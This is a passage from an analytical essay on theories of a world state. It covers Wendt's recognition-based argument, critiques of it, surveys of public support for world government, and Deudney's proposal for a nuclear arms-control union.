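He attributes that change to the struggle for recognition, an idea he takes from G. W. F. Hegel, who wrote about it in the early nineteenth century. To recognise people is to treat them as subjects with rights, whom one may not harm without giving a reason. A slave or an enemy in the state of nature has no such standing, so others may kill or use them as they like. People therefore want recognition for their safety, but Wendt thinks they also want it because nobody can have an identity alone. A woman is a teacher, for example, only if students accept her as one. He considers the desire for recognition as important as the desire for security and points out that people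 often die for recognition in wars and revolutions.

Thin recognition is the legal standing of an independent person, which is the same for everyone who has it. Thick recognition is respect for what makes a person or group special, such as being virtuous, a great power or God's chosen people. The demand for thick recognition has no natural limit, so no state could satisfy it completely. In the January draft, Wendt set thick recognition aside as irrelevant because a state cannot create it. In the published version, he accepts that it can matter but requires only that people pursue it lawfully and without violence. This change is sensible because a great power that demands special status may be harder to satisfy than one that wants only equal rights.

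Wendt argues that when two parties recognise each other, they also begin to form a group. The European states that accepted one another's sovereignty in the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 became separate legal persons, but also members of a society with common rules, which they were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. They may have done this out of self-interest, but their rights now depended on the society, and Wendt expects members to become loyal to a group once they appreciate that they depend on it. One difficulty with this argument is that a common outsider helped to hold that society together, and a world state would not have one.

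The struggle for recognition takes place between groups as well as between persons. A French citizen may have full rights in France and still die in a war because she is French. Sovereignty is therefore inherently unequal recognition, since each state protects its own members and reserves the right to kill those of other states. Groups want recognition from one another partly because their members share this fate. Wendt adds that they do not necessarily want to give recognition in return.

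Wendt gives a practical and a psychological reason why the strong would recognise the weak. The practical reason is that people who lack recognition obey half-heartedly, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources once they start to resist. The psychological reason comes from Hegel's account of a master and a slave. The master wants recognition, but the slave's recognition doesn't satisfy him because he regards the slave as worthless. He can be satisfied only by recognition from someone he recognises in return.

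The practical reason is the stronger of the two. Masters who wanted respect could usually get it from other masters, and slavery lasted for thousands of years. Wendt accepts that unequal societies have often lasted a very long time. Their members may fear death more than they resent their position, may have learned to think they deserve it, or may be unable to organise a revolt. He claims only that the desire for recognition undermines such societies in the long run, and he sets no limit on how long that may take.

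### The five stages

| Stage | Who has recognition | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nobody; states regard one another as enemies | Any protection from conquest |
| Society of states | States, but not one another's citizens | Protection from limited war |
| World society | States and individuals, who expect peaceful settlement of disputes | Any duty to help the victim of an attack |
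| Collective security | The same, with a duty of mutual defence | Power to hold members to their promises |
| World state | The same, with enforceable rights | Full protection from crime and outside shocks |

The order of the stages is more logical than historical. Each stage solves a problem that the previous one left open, but the world could skip stages or slip back.

A strong state can conquer a weak one, and a series of conquests might leave a single ruler over the whole world. Wendt expects the conquered peoples to break away eventually if that ruler refuses to recognise them as equals. If the ruler does recognise them, conquest will have led to a stable world state more quickly. Two equally strong states cannot conquer each other, so they keep preparing for war until they are exhausted and agree to recognise each other. More destructive weapons make this happen sooner. Wendt describes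 the Peace of Westphalia as a rough example of this process.

In the society of states that follows, governments accept one another's right to exist but may still fight for territory or other advantages. These wars become more expensive as weapons improve. Citizens also have less reason to risk their lives in them, because their country's existence is no longer in question. Over time the public's reluctance makes leaders more cautious, and they learn to settle their disputes without war. Wendt notes the resemblance to the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight one another, but he leaves open whether states have to be democratic for the public's reluctance to have this effect.

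Wendt tests the theory against the Second World War, which he regards as a fall from the second stage back to the first. If Germany, Italy and Japan had conquered the world, he argues, either their subjects would have revolted and broken up the empire, restoring anarchy and its pressures, or the conquerors would have recognised them as equals, producing a world state. Either way, the movement towards a world state would have resumed. This assumes that an empire cannot suppress its subjects indefinitely, which a critic would dispute. It also leaves out what happens to people in the meantime, since even a conquest that delayed progress by three centuries would count in the theory as a temporary setback.

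World society extends recognition to individuals and rules out war as a way to settle disputes. But if a revolution brought an aggressive government to power somewhere, no other state would have a duty to stop it. Wendt uses an example with three states to explain why states would take on that duty. A and B are at peace and save a great deal of money because neither has to guard their common border. C then threatens B but leaves A alone. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to help B. B would have the same reason to help A, so they form a permanent alliance. States that recognize this shared interest survive more often than states that do not, so the practice of forming such alliances spreads.

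The example works partly because A is next door and nobody else can help. In a world of about 200 states, most would be far from any given victim, which brings back the collective action problem. Wendt thinks states at this stage would identify with one another enough to overcome it, and he cites the coalition that fought the Gulf War in 1991 and the survival of NATO after the Cold War. Both show that states will sometimes fight or prepare to fight for others. But the United States led both and paid much of the cost, so they are weaker evidence of what states would do without a dominant power.

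### From collective security to a world state

Once every state has promised to defend every other, it is hard to see what more anyone would want, and Kant's theory of progress stops at about this point, with a voluntary federation. In the January draft, Wendt called the move beyond it "the most difficult step in the argument". He has to show that collective security is unstable and that its failure would lead to a world state rather than back to an older kind of anarchy.

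Wendt finds two weaknesses in collective security. The first is that members are still sovereign, so any member can leave and rearm, and the others have no right to stop it. That is a serious flaw in a scheme meant to contain weapons. The second, which he considers more important, is that a sovereign state keeps the right to withdraw its recognition of others and kill them. Even if it promised never to use that right and kept the promise for generations, everybody else would still depend on its goodwill.

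Wendt gives three reasons why the world would then go on to form a world state. People would remember what anarchy had been like, as Europeans remembered two world wars when they began to unite. States that already defended one another would find it hard to justify refusing to make the duty binding, since the only reason to refuse would be to keep the option of changing their minds. He thinks these two reasons only remove resistance. The third, positive reason is that recognition without enforcement is not really recognition, because it depends on the other party's choice, which makes it charity rather than a right.

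This may be a good account of what a right is, but it does not follow that people will struggle until all their rights are enforceable. They might be content with a promise that others have kept for a century. Canadians live beside a far stronger country that no higher authority can restrain, yet they have not insisted that they need a world state to feel secure or respected. Wendt could say that their recognition is incomplete, but he would still need to show that they mind enough to change the world's political order.

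Weak states gain protection from a world state and lose little, so Wendt considers individuals and small powers the main drivers of the process. Great powers are the hardest case for his argument because they can already defend themselves, protect their wealth by restricting immigration and treat other states more or less as they like. Wendt argues that this position will not last. Destructive weapons will spread to small states and groups (he mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda), and small and middle powers will unite into new great powers that can balance the old ones. A great power will eventually have to choose between facing growing threats and accepting a world in which others have the recognition they want. He thinks a rational government would choose the second.

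The spread of weapons puts real pressure on a great power, but it can respond without giving up its right to act alone. It can try to prevent the spread, deter the states that acquire the weapons, and settle particular grievances. Wendt had accepted Kavka's point that deterrence can make anarchy bearable, and he does not explain why it would stop doing so at this stage. Deterrence works poorly against a terrorist group with no territory to threaten, but such a group may want supremacy, so the equal recognition a world state offers might not satisfy it. If small states do unite into new great powers and start arms races, the world might return to an earlier stage.

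Kavka's other problem, the danger of submitting first, raises a related difficulty. Wendt can answer that by this stage states trust one another so much that submission no longer feels dangerous, but states with that much trust would have little need of a world state to protect them. States without it would still be afraid to go first. The argument works best when states trust one another enough to disarm or share control but still worry about what a future government might do. The EU is some evidence that this condition exists, although its members have been slowest to share control of their armed forces.

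By 2015 Wendt thought the last step also needed a moral argument, which he had treated as a separate matter in 2003. He now assumed that liberal democracy would spread everywhere and argued that its principles conflict with sovereignty. Liberals believe that nobody may be killed arbitrarily, yet a state at war may kill innocent foreigners without answering to anyone. He asked his audience to imagine the American army retaking a gang-ridden part of Cleveland and accidentally killing hundreds of residents. Americans would demand that someone answer for the deaths, but Iraqis who lost relatives in the 2003 invasion had no such recourse. Supporters of democracy believe that power should be accountable to those it affects, yet American decisions affect many people who cannot vote in the United States.

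Wendt conceded that nobody could force the United States to join. He thought Americans would eventually choose to, because they could not keep denying others what they demanded for themselves, and because respect given out of fear does not satisfy. At least for a democracy, this is a more plausible motive than the threat of new rivals, but it makes the conclusion less certain. In 2003 he had described liberal theories of progress as contingent because they depend on conditions such as the spread of democracy. The last step of his own argument now depended on that condition too, and on citizens acting on a principle even when it greatly reduced their country's power.

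### Despotism, nationalism and the missing outsider

Wendt also considers whether a world state would break up. It could prevent members from leaving, but he does not think force alone would hold it together, so he looks for anything internal that would make it collapse.

Kant feared that a world state would be despotic. Wendt replies that a despotic world state could exist but would not last, because its subjects would go on struggling for equality. A stable one would recognise everyone as an equal, so he thinks it unlikely to be despotic. Its greatest problem would be distance, since one vote among billions counts for very little. He answers that large democracies already have this problem, and in the talk he cites India, which has more than a billion people and hundreds of languages. He also asks his critics to consider the alternative, in which a sovereign state that kills foreigners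 answers to nobody, which he regards as a kind of despotism too.

That last point is fair, and people who worry about a tyrannical world state often overlook it. But the rest of the answer deals only with the end of the process. If a despotic world empire is a possible stage on the way, its instability will not much comfort the people who live under it. Wendt said in 2015 that a world state would probably form gradually and voluntarily, as the EU did, and that governments would insist on democratic safeguards before joining. This is more reassuring than the theory of recognition, but it is a forecast that the world will take one of the several paths his theory allows.

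Wendt thinks nationalism supports his theory, even though the number of states rose sharply in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not treat them as full subjects, and they fought for recognition and won it. He argues that only peoples with their own standing can freely agree to join something larger, so the break-up of empires prepares the way for a stable union. This is convincing as a description of decolonisation, and many of the new states did join international organisations soon after independence. But it makes the theory hard to test, because if mergers count as consolidation and break-ups count as preparation for it, a change in the number of states can hardly be evidence against the theory.

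The third objection comes from the theory of recognition itself. If every self needs another to recognise it, a state that includes every human has nobody outside it to do so. Wendt answers that the world state and its members would recognise each other, as a country and its citizens do. He admits that existing countries also define themselves against foreigners, and suggests that a world state could define itself against its own violent past, though he grants that the past cannot literally recognise anyone. Modern Germany does something like this with the Nazi period. The comparison is helpful, but Germany also has neighbours, allies and rivals, so it does not show that a memory would be enough without them.

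Wendt does not expect politics to end with a world state. People would still argue over poverty, pollution and status. Some would still use violence, but the authorities would treat it as crime rather than war.

Critics, including Shannon (2005) in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that an inevitable outcome leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt had anticipated this objection and replied that people choose the path and are responsible for what happens along it, even if all paths lead to a world state. He also saw that belief in an inevitable world state could be dangerous, since somebody might use it to justify a war against those who refused to join. Nazis and Bolsheviks had committed terrible crimes out of a similar belief in historical inevitability. He thought this danger gave people a reason to act better, but nothing in his theory would restrain a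 government that wanted to bring about a world state sooner.

Wendt's own advice to governments was peaceful. If a world state is coming, they should accept international law, help shape the new institutions and get the best terms they can while they can still negotiate. As Wendt acknowledged, this advice is useful only if the world state is not too far off. A government has little reason to give up freedom of action now for better terms in 200 years.

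## 2005 to 2026: the replies to Wendt and the question of consent

In his advice to governments, Wendt assumed that they still had choices to make on the way to a world state. In 2005 the political scientist Vaughn Shannon argued that Wendt's theory depends on human choice but also rules it out. It depends on choice because people decide whether to recognize one another. But if every series of decisions ends in a world state, no decision affects the outcome.

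Wendt had made his name with nearly the opposite view, writing in 1992 that "anarchy is what states make of it", meaning that the lack of a world government does not force states to be enemies. Shannon thought Wendt should have kept to this view. People can change the social structures that shape them, Shannon argued, so history can move backward as well as forward, and a world state is possible but not inevitable. Shannon also thought the claim of inevitability distracted scholars from asking which decisions and conditions could bring a world state about.

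Wendt replied in the same issue that the whole system can develop in a direction none of its members intended, while each of them continues to make choices. He also thought teleological thinking could strengthen people's sense of agency. The joint summary of Shannon's article and the reply lists three benefits: people become aware that their everyday actions help or hinder the outcome, they can hope for a world state, and they come to believe that a collective can decide its own fate as an individual can.

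The first part of the reply is sound. Gamblers choose their bets freely, and the casino still makes money. But the casino knows the odds and takes thousands of bets a night, while Wendt has only one world and doesn't know the odds. The last benefit he claims also fits badly with inevitability, because a humanity that can decide its own fate can decide to keep living in separate states.

### Where the process could stop

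Wendt expects unmet demands for recognition to keep pushing the world towards a single state. Yet since 1945 most peoples seeking recognition have asked for their own state. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193. Wendt treats the increase as preparation for a later union, but a people that has won its independence may already have what it wanted.

In *What's Wrong With a World State*, his side of a debate with Wendt at Hiram College, the political scientist Burns (2015) agrees that people want respect but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Europeans and South Koreans resent having American forces protect them year after year, and he would let them defend themselves. Ukraine is evidence for both men. Ukrainians have fought Russia for recognition as a separate nation, and their government applied to join the European Union within days of the 2022 invasion. But a people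 that feels exposed can also seek respect by building nuclear weapons, so the desire for recognition may spread the weapons that a world state is supposed to control.

The process could also stop at an unequal order that nobody can upset. In Hegel's story the master needs the slave for his labour and his esteem. A rich country that keeps poor foreigners out needs neither from them. Wendt's own example is the border between the United States and Mexico. If the United States opened it, he argues, unskilled workers would move north, and wages would fall there and rise in Mexico. The closed border is thus one reason Americans are rich. This inequality is fairly easy to maintain because the people it harms live under another government, which has to deal with their discontent.

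Inside a country, the burden of suppression falls on the rulers themselves, and its size depends partly on technology. Wendt's theory accounts for the growing power of weapons but not for improvements in surveillance. If a government can identify the organisers of a revolt before they have any followers, its subjects may want recognition as much as ever but be unable to win it.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against Wendt's theory. He allows that progress may go "two steps forward, one step back" and sets no deadline for it, so no war, secession or century of stagnation could refute him. In his talk at Hiram College, however, he offered some evidence that later events could test. He said that great powers had increasingly asked the UN to authorise their use of force, as in the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, though not in Kosovo or Iraq, and that governments now regarded conquest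 as completely illegitimate.

Wendt gave the talk on 28 February 2014 and published it in 2015, according to Korab-Karpowicz's *Why a World State Is Unnecessary* (2018). Russian troops were seizing Crimea the week he gave it. When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine eight years later, 141 states condemned the invasion in the UN General Assembly, so Wendt was right about what most governments think of conquest. But Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The trend he saw towards collective control of force has not continued among the great powers, though his theory allows for this as one more setback.

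An article on path dependence published by E-International Relations makes a more general objection that it applies to Wendt's world state, among other targets. Path dependence means that an early and perhaps accidental event can settle which institutions a society ends up with, because each step along a path makes it harder to leave. The article argues that nobody can predict where institutions will end up if the events that redirect them are close to random. Wendt's theory needs the international system to keep changing until it reaches a world state. But if an arrangement becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, shocks may never dislodge it, and states have had centuries to build armies, school systems and national loyalties around their separate existence.

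### Several possible futures

Other scholars have continued to study the possibility of a world state without claiming that it is inevitable. Albert, Harste and colleagues (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the future of the world state, present it as one of several possible outcomes. They also argue that parts of a world state already exist. International bodies make some decisions that bind everyone, human rights law sets minimum standards for governments, and people appeal to an "international community" as if it were a public. On this view, world statehood can overlap with national states without replacing them. They suggest that writers who call a world state inevitable miss this because they imagine a nation-state enlarged to cover the planet.

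This looser definition makes a world state easier to find but less useful against a weapon, because a collection of courts, agencies and standards does not control missiles. The contributors to the issue also disagree about how much further the process could go. Christopher Chase-Dunn and Hiroko Inoue describe one future in which great calamities come first and another in which a worldwide network of left-wing movements helps to build a democratic global government without such calamities. Bob Jessop thinks a world state could exist formally, but that unequal states and an uneven world market would shape what it did. He considers it unlikely to become the dominant level of government.

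If a world state is only one possible outcome, its probability depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. If each year there is a small, constant chance *w* that a world state forms and a small, constant chance *c* that a catastrophe ends the process, the chance that the world state comes first is about *w*/(*w* + *c*). If *w* is 0.5 per cent (an average wait of 200 years) and *c* is 0.1 per cent, the world state comes first about 83 per cent of the time. If *c* is 1 per cent, that falls to about 33 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But a world state is certain only if *c* is zero, and people who want one because they fear a catastrophe cannot believe that the risk is zero.

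People's decisions affect both numbers, so their reasons for accepting a world state matter. Heikki Patomäki, another contributor, examines what could make a world political community legitimate to its members. He thinks the usual arguments from security and economics work up to a point and then become irrelevant or even self-defeating. Fear might persuade people to create an authority, but an authority that justifies itself by fear has a reason to keep them afraid, and it loses its justification if it removes the danger. Patomäki thinks a lasting community would depend on moral learning and a shared identity, and he notes that identities tend to be tied to particular groups. He therefore considers a world state possible, but only under conditions that may never arise.

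### The democratic case for a world state

Wendt's moral argument for a world state was partly about the killing of foreigners. At Hiram College he also objected that sovereign states shut foreigners out. Liberal societies would never stop their own citizens from moving to a richer town, he argued, but they stop people at the border. So a child born in Bangladesh has far worse prospects than one born in the United States, purely by accident of birth.

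The usual defence is that a people is a free association, which owes a vote only to its own members. Wendt replies with what democratic theorists call the boundary problem. A people cannot decide by vote who its members are, because it would first need to know who can vote. Countries settled the question by language, ethnicity or historical accident, none of which is a democratic reason for excluding anyone. Wendt concludes that if power should answer to the people it affects, everyone on earth should have a say in how to divide the world.

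This is a good argument for questioning existing borders, but it does not establish the need for a world state. Wendt accepts that people could choose to separate after such a discussion, so a fair worldwide vote might produce 190 sovereign states with a better claim to their territory. His world state would also not resolve the complaint about borders. It would control only organised violence, so its members could keep their immigration laws, which would leave the child in Bangladesh no better off.

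Ronald Tinnevelt, another contributor introduced by Albert and colleagues, doubts that a world state could remain so limited. If everyone affected by a decision deserves a say in it, the world state should make more decisions as more of them have effects across borders. The principle Wendt uses to justify a small world state could thus keep enlarging it. A federal constitution might slow this growth by reserving some powers to the members, but Tinnevelt thinks even a minimal world state would have to keep a fragile balance.

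Cabrera (2017), in *Global Government Revisited*, accepts the larger conclusion. He argues that states are biased towards their own citizens and too ready to presume their own actions are just, so securing basic rights for everyone will probably require a democratic world government eventually. Joan Cocks replies that his criticism of sovereign states is "right on target". She agrees that they have put national interests ahead of human ones on climate change, nuclear proliferation and weapons in space. But she thinks he assumes too easily that a world government would behave better, since a world parliament could contain a majority with interests of its own.

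A state can also be held accountable to foreigners without merging with other states. An international court could try its soldiers, or its own courts could hear claims from the families of people it has killed. Wendt would object that a powerful state can refuse, and the United States has stayed out of the International Criminal Court. That shows how weak these milder remedies are against a great power, but a great power can also refuse to join a world state.

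The disagreement is partly about the meaning of freedom. Republican theorists define freedom as non-domination, so you are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over you, whether or not they would use it. By that standard, as Wendt says, an Iraqi in 2003 was unfree in relation to Washington. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate among republican and democratic theorists over whether a world state would create the conditions for non-domination or destroy them. A world state would end the power of one country over another by setting up a power over all of them, so the answer depends on whether its subjects could control it.

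### Self-government and the nation-state

Burns thinks they could not. His deepest objection is that people learn to govern themselves inside particular communities. Love of what is admirable grows outward from the family to the tribe, the city and the nation, and inherited customs teach people courage, honesty and a readiness to resist despotism. Checks and balances depend on the character of the people who run them. He argues that a world state could train officials but could not educate citizens this way. It would have to treat strong local loyalties as a threat to peace, and so would weaken the habits that keep a government free.

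Burns sees the European Union as a foretaste of this, with officials regulating the details of daily life and ordinary people losing control of their own laws. He reads Kant's "soulless despotism" the same way. Wendt had suggested that modern technology removes part of Kant's difficulty, but Burns replies that "communication does not produce community".

Some of this is persuasive. A vote means more to people who share newspapers, parties and a language in which to argue, and a world electorate would share much less of this than a national one. But nations also contain strangers with very different lives and beliefs. In research published in 2019, Thomas Hale and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi questioned the assumption that people's political preferences are generally closer to those of their compatriots than to those of foreigners. People can also be loyal to more than one community, as a Bavarian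 can be to both Bavaria and Germany. And if a world state controlled only organised violence, countries would keep the schools and traditions that Burns cares about.

Burns also values the conflict itself. He quotes Churchill's speech of June 1940, which urged the British to make the coming battle "their finest hour", and says that a world state would leave no such hours. Courage mattered in 1940 because pilots and sailors could defend the island. Courage would not stop a missile, and most victims of a nuclear war would have no chance to show it. Burns also does not answer Wendt's question about the people on the other side. His description of the United States as a "powerful, benign leader" would not persuade the Iraqi families in Wendt's example.

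W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz, a political philosopher, makes a calmer case for a world of many states. He thinks the usual debate offers a false choice between lawless anarchy and a universal empire. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius described an alternative, an early form of what Hedley Bull later called international society. Grotius rejected a universal empire because he thought it would do more harm than good. He also included Asian rulers among the sovereigns with whom Europeans could make treaties, at a time when many Europeans claimed a right to conquer them. Korab-Karpowicz regards the UN as the practical form of this society.

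He argues that separate states preserve different cultures and ways of life, and that this diversity keeps humanity progressing. One country can try a policy and others can copy it or avoid it. A world state would have no other country to learn from, and none to show that a disastrous policy was a mistake. Any estimate of a world state's dangers should include the loss of this advantage.

Diversity among states is less helpful when one country's mistake can kill people everywhere. Like Hobbes, Korab-Karpowicz thinks individuals can be fairly secure while their states are not, as long as no armed conflict breaks out. But the argument for a global authority starts from the claim that armed conflict will eventually break out. The case for many states is very strong if that claim is wrong, but if it is right, their diversity lasts only until the war. Korab-Karpowicz also limits his conclusion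 to "this stage of human development", which leaves room for a union that grows slowly out of shared culture, as he thinks Kant intended.

### What people told the pollsters

Supporters and opponents of a world government have often assumed that ordinary people would reject it. Supporters conclude that it is infeasible, and opponents add that imposing it would be wrong. Many theorists distance themselves from the idea, including some who propose something very like it. The political theorist Shmuel Nili suggested in 2015 that this caution may partly be a strategic mistake.

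Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested the assumption. Between 2017 and 2021 they surveyed 42,469 people online, nearly all of them in national samples from 17 countries with 54 per cent of the world's population. They randomly divided each sample into groups and showed each group a different proposal. One group read only about a "world government". Another read about a democratic one, which would represent people worldwide through free and fair elections or "other ways of citizen participation". A third read about a government with "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read the second and third descriptions combined. In 2021 some groups read versions that mentioned the coronavirus pandemic instead of the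 other issues.

People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option. Because the proposals were randomly assigned, the differences between groups show the effect of the wording.

| Proposal | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| World government, no details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
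| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, with the pandemic as the example | 72% | 74% |

Adding a few words to describe the world government as democratic and limited to global issues turned a narrow majority against it into a large majority in favour. Most people in 11 of the 17 countries rejected the proposal without these details, but most people in every country except the United States supported it with them. Support for the detailed version ranged from 75 to 82 per cent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, and was 58 per cent in Argentina and 56 per cent in Russia. In the United States, 55 per cent opposed even this version, and 70 per cent opposed the one without details.

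The pandemic figures are not quite comparable with the others. Ghassim and Pauli used those versions only in the last round, which left out the United States, Russia and Britain, the three countries where majorities opposed at least one of the more detailed proposals. China and India have about two-thirds of the 17 countries' population, so in the population-weighted column, about two-thirds of each of the first four figures depends on some 2,300 respondents from those two countries, divided among the different wordings. All the samples came from online panels, which reach wealthier and better-connected people more easily, and respondents in China and Egypt may also have been cautious about answering political questions. Still, the increase from the bare proposal to the detailed ones is large, and these problems do not explain it, since they affected all the groups alike.

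Support tended to be higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful, although 17 countries are too few to separate these influences. This pattern broadly fits Wendt's expectation that weak states would favour a world state and great powers would resist it. It fits less well with his later argument that democratic principles would draw citizens towards a world state, because the combined proposal won 64 per cent support in free countries and 74 per cent in the rest, when each country counts equally. People who have political rights may fear losing them, while people without them may hope that a world government would provide some.

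*Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (Ghassim) raises another difficulty for Wendt. The study drew on about 42,000 people in 17 countries, most of whom did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. If they feel no great contradiction between their principles and the present system, they are unlikely to replace it on those grounds. They might support a world government because they hope it would solve problems, but that is a different motive and depends on results.

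### From support to consent

Consenting to a government means accepting its right to give you orders, including ones you dislike. Supporting a proposal in the surveys required much less. In the equally weighted results for the combined proposal, 28 of the 69 percentage points came from people who "somewhat" supported it. Nobody asked respondents whether their country should give up its army or nuclear weapons, whether it could leave, or whether foreign police could arrest its leaders. The proposal mentioned peace and the power to deal with global issues, but not that this power might be used against the respondent's own country.

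The proposal also promised that national governments would keep control of non-global matters, but it didn't specify who would decide which matters qualified. Respondents may have liked the world government's power, the limit on it, or both, and the experiment didn't measure these separately. If Tinnevelt is right that a world state would struggle to respect such a limit, some respondents were supporting a government that could not last long.

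Opinions can also change quickly on a question that no major party is campaigning on. Ghassim and Pauli point out that other surveys found American majorities in favour of a "global democracy" or a "supranational organization" with binding powers, so even the American result depends on the wording, some of which opponents would choose in a real campaign. Governments can also withdraw from global institutions without asking voters. Argentina's government announced in February 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, two weeks after President Trump ordered the United States to do the same, although most Argentines in the survey had favoured a democratic world government with far greater powers than the WHO's.

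The surveys refute the claim that people everywhere reject world government. They suggest that a government that proposed a limited, democratic version would find public sympathy in most countries. But a majority in one country cannot consent on behalf of another. If Kleingeld reads Kant correctly, even a large majority of humanity would have no right to force a self-governing people into a union.

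This matters most for nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries, the United States and Russia had the lowest support for the combined proposal, and they own most of the world's warheads. If only willing peoples founded the authority, it would begin without the American arsenal and perhaps without the slightly larger Russian one. Including both countries without their consent would require coercing the two countries best able to resist.

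## 2007 to 2025: whether nuclear safety needs a world state or a looser union

The United States and Russia might be more willing to join a union that asked less of them than a world state would. Deudney has been designing such a union since the early 1980s. He agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons have made anarchy among states too dangerous, but he thinks a world state would be dangerous too. Under his plan, states would dismantle their nuclear weapons without handing them to anyone, and would then monitor and restrain one another. Craig thinks such a union would either be too weak to work or turn into a world state.

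### How weapons outgrew the state

Deudney's theory begins with violence interdependence, his term for how far actors in a given space can destroy one another. Where it is low, people can be fairly safe without a common government. Two villages separated by mountains need no common ruler if neither can get an army across. Once a road crosses the mountains, each village can burn the other, and the lack of a common authority becomes dangerous. Better weapons and faster transport have the same effect as the road, so the area that needs a common authority has grown over time.

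Gunpowder greatly increased the size a state needed to be to defend itself. A medieval lord in a stone castle could defy his king for months, but cannon could bring down the walls in days. Few lords could afford many cannon, or the thick new fortresses that resisted them, so kings, who could, absorbed their lands into larger states. Industrial war then made countries the size of France too small to defend themselves. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, while the Soviet Union survived a much bigger invasion the next year partly because it could retreat hundreds of miles and move its factories east. In Craig's summary of the theory, this process ended with two superpowers the size of continents.

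Nuclear missiles can reach any place on earth in less than an hour, so even the largest country no longer has room to retreat from them. By the logic of the earlier enlargements, only a political unit as large as the planet could now protect its people.

*On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), an interview with Deudney, restates the argument of his book *Bounding Power* (2007) and explains why no such unit has formed. In the past, states usually grew by conquest or by uniting against outside enemies. Nuclear weapons make it easier for countries to destroy one another but harder to conquer one another, and the planet has no outside enemies. Countries therefore need to leave anarchy, but the usual ways of doing so are blocked. Deudney concludes that people have wrongly assumed that a world government must be a world state.

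History does not fit the theory neatly. Switzerland survived the arrival of both cannon and bombers, and there are many more small states today than in 1945. Deudney could reply that most of them are protected by a larger country. He would have more difficulty answering the objection that deterrence still protects states. In an essay for a book on non-nuclear peace, Craig points out that North Korea can protect itself from the United States with only a few bombs. If deterrence counts as protection, a small country can be viable, so Deudney's conclusion depends on deterrence eventually failing.

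### The American union before the Civil War

Deudney's model for a government that is not a state is the United States between 1787 and 1861, which he described in *The Philadelphian system* (1995). He argued there that realists offer a false choice between anarchy and hierarchy, where one authority rules the rest. In his alternative, negarchy, the parts of a political order restrain one another.

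The early American union had a president, a Congress and courts, but it was not a state by Weber's definition, because it did not have a monopoly of legitimate violence. The states kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. But the states were not independent countries either, since they could not make treaties with foreign powers. Each had an equal vote in the Senate, which Madison regarded as a way for the states to protect what sovereignty they had left.

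This arrangement interests Deudney because governments kill people too. Soviet records show about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, when the country was formally at peace. *The Philadelphian system* cites John Locke's remark that a person is worse off facing one man who commands 100,000 others than facing 100,000 separate men. The world federalists of the 1940s knew this danger. A committee in Chicago drafted a full democratic constitution for the world, and others proposed a state that would hold nuclear weapons and do nothing else. Deudney thinks none of their safeguards was strong enough, so he starts with restraints on weapons instead of building a world state and then looking for ways to control it.

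He also thinks a world government would need less power than a national one because it would have no foreign enemies. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 considered having two chief executives, like Rome's two consuls, but decided that an army in the field needs one commander. Presidents later gained power as the United States competed more intensely with other countries. A world government might manage without a commander-in-chief or a large force of its own.

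But the American example also counts against him. Fear of foreign attack was one reason the states united, and a world union would have nothing comparable to hold it together. Peace among the states also depended on a balance between slave and free states, which Congress maintained for decades by admitting new ones in pairs. Minnesota and Oregon entered as free states in 1858 and 1859 with no slave states to match them, and many Southerners concluded they could not recover the balance. Eleven states seceded, and the war that followed killed about 700,000 people and produced a much stronger central government. The union's restraints had protected the states from one another for 74 years, but nearly four million people were still enslaved when the war began.

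### Taking the weapons apart

Unlike the American union, Deudney's nuclear union would give its members an explicit right to leave. No member could have nuclear weapons ready for use, and the union's own bodies would have almost no armed force. In *Going Critical* (2019), he described the goal as an arms-control system so important that even the strongest states would depend on it for their security. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) reports that Deudney prefers this union to a world state mainly because he thinks governments are far more likely to accept verified cuts in one another's weapons than to create a central body with decisive military power.

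Deudney's 2024 chapter gives the most detailed account of how the union would work. Countries would first inventory all the uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs. They would stop making plutonium and cut back uranium enrichment. He thinks this is manageable because bombs are impossible without these materials, the materials give off detectable radiation, and the world's entire stock would fit in a school gymnasium.

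Members would then dismantle all their deployed weapons, but each nuclear power would keep the means to rebuild some of them in what Deudney calls a recessed arsenal. The parts would be stored in isolated, heavily fortified sites with defences against aircraft and missiles. Every country's sites would be alike, and the other countries would monitor them. As in Schell's version of the idea, the ability to rebuild would deter attack, but a false alarm or a panicking leader could no longer start a nuclear war within minutes.

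The union would use the extra time to prevent any single person from deciding to use a nuclear weapon. Members would amend their constitutions in parallel to require the agreement of several authorities. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney had also considered letting a global agency hold part of the launch codes. Courts open to everyone would try individuals who broke the rules, including heads of government. Laboratories would publish their weapons research to make it harder for one country to surprise the rest with an invention. Schools would teach what nuclear weapons do, and leaders would take oaths to the union. Deudney also suggests setting off a bomb from time to time in a remote place, with the leaders sitting as close as they safely can.

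He compares states in the nuclear age to eggs, which break when they collide, and says they need an egg carton rather than a bigger egg. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that states may try to escape whatever restrains them.

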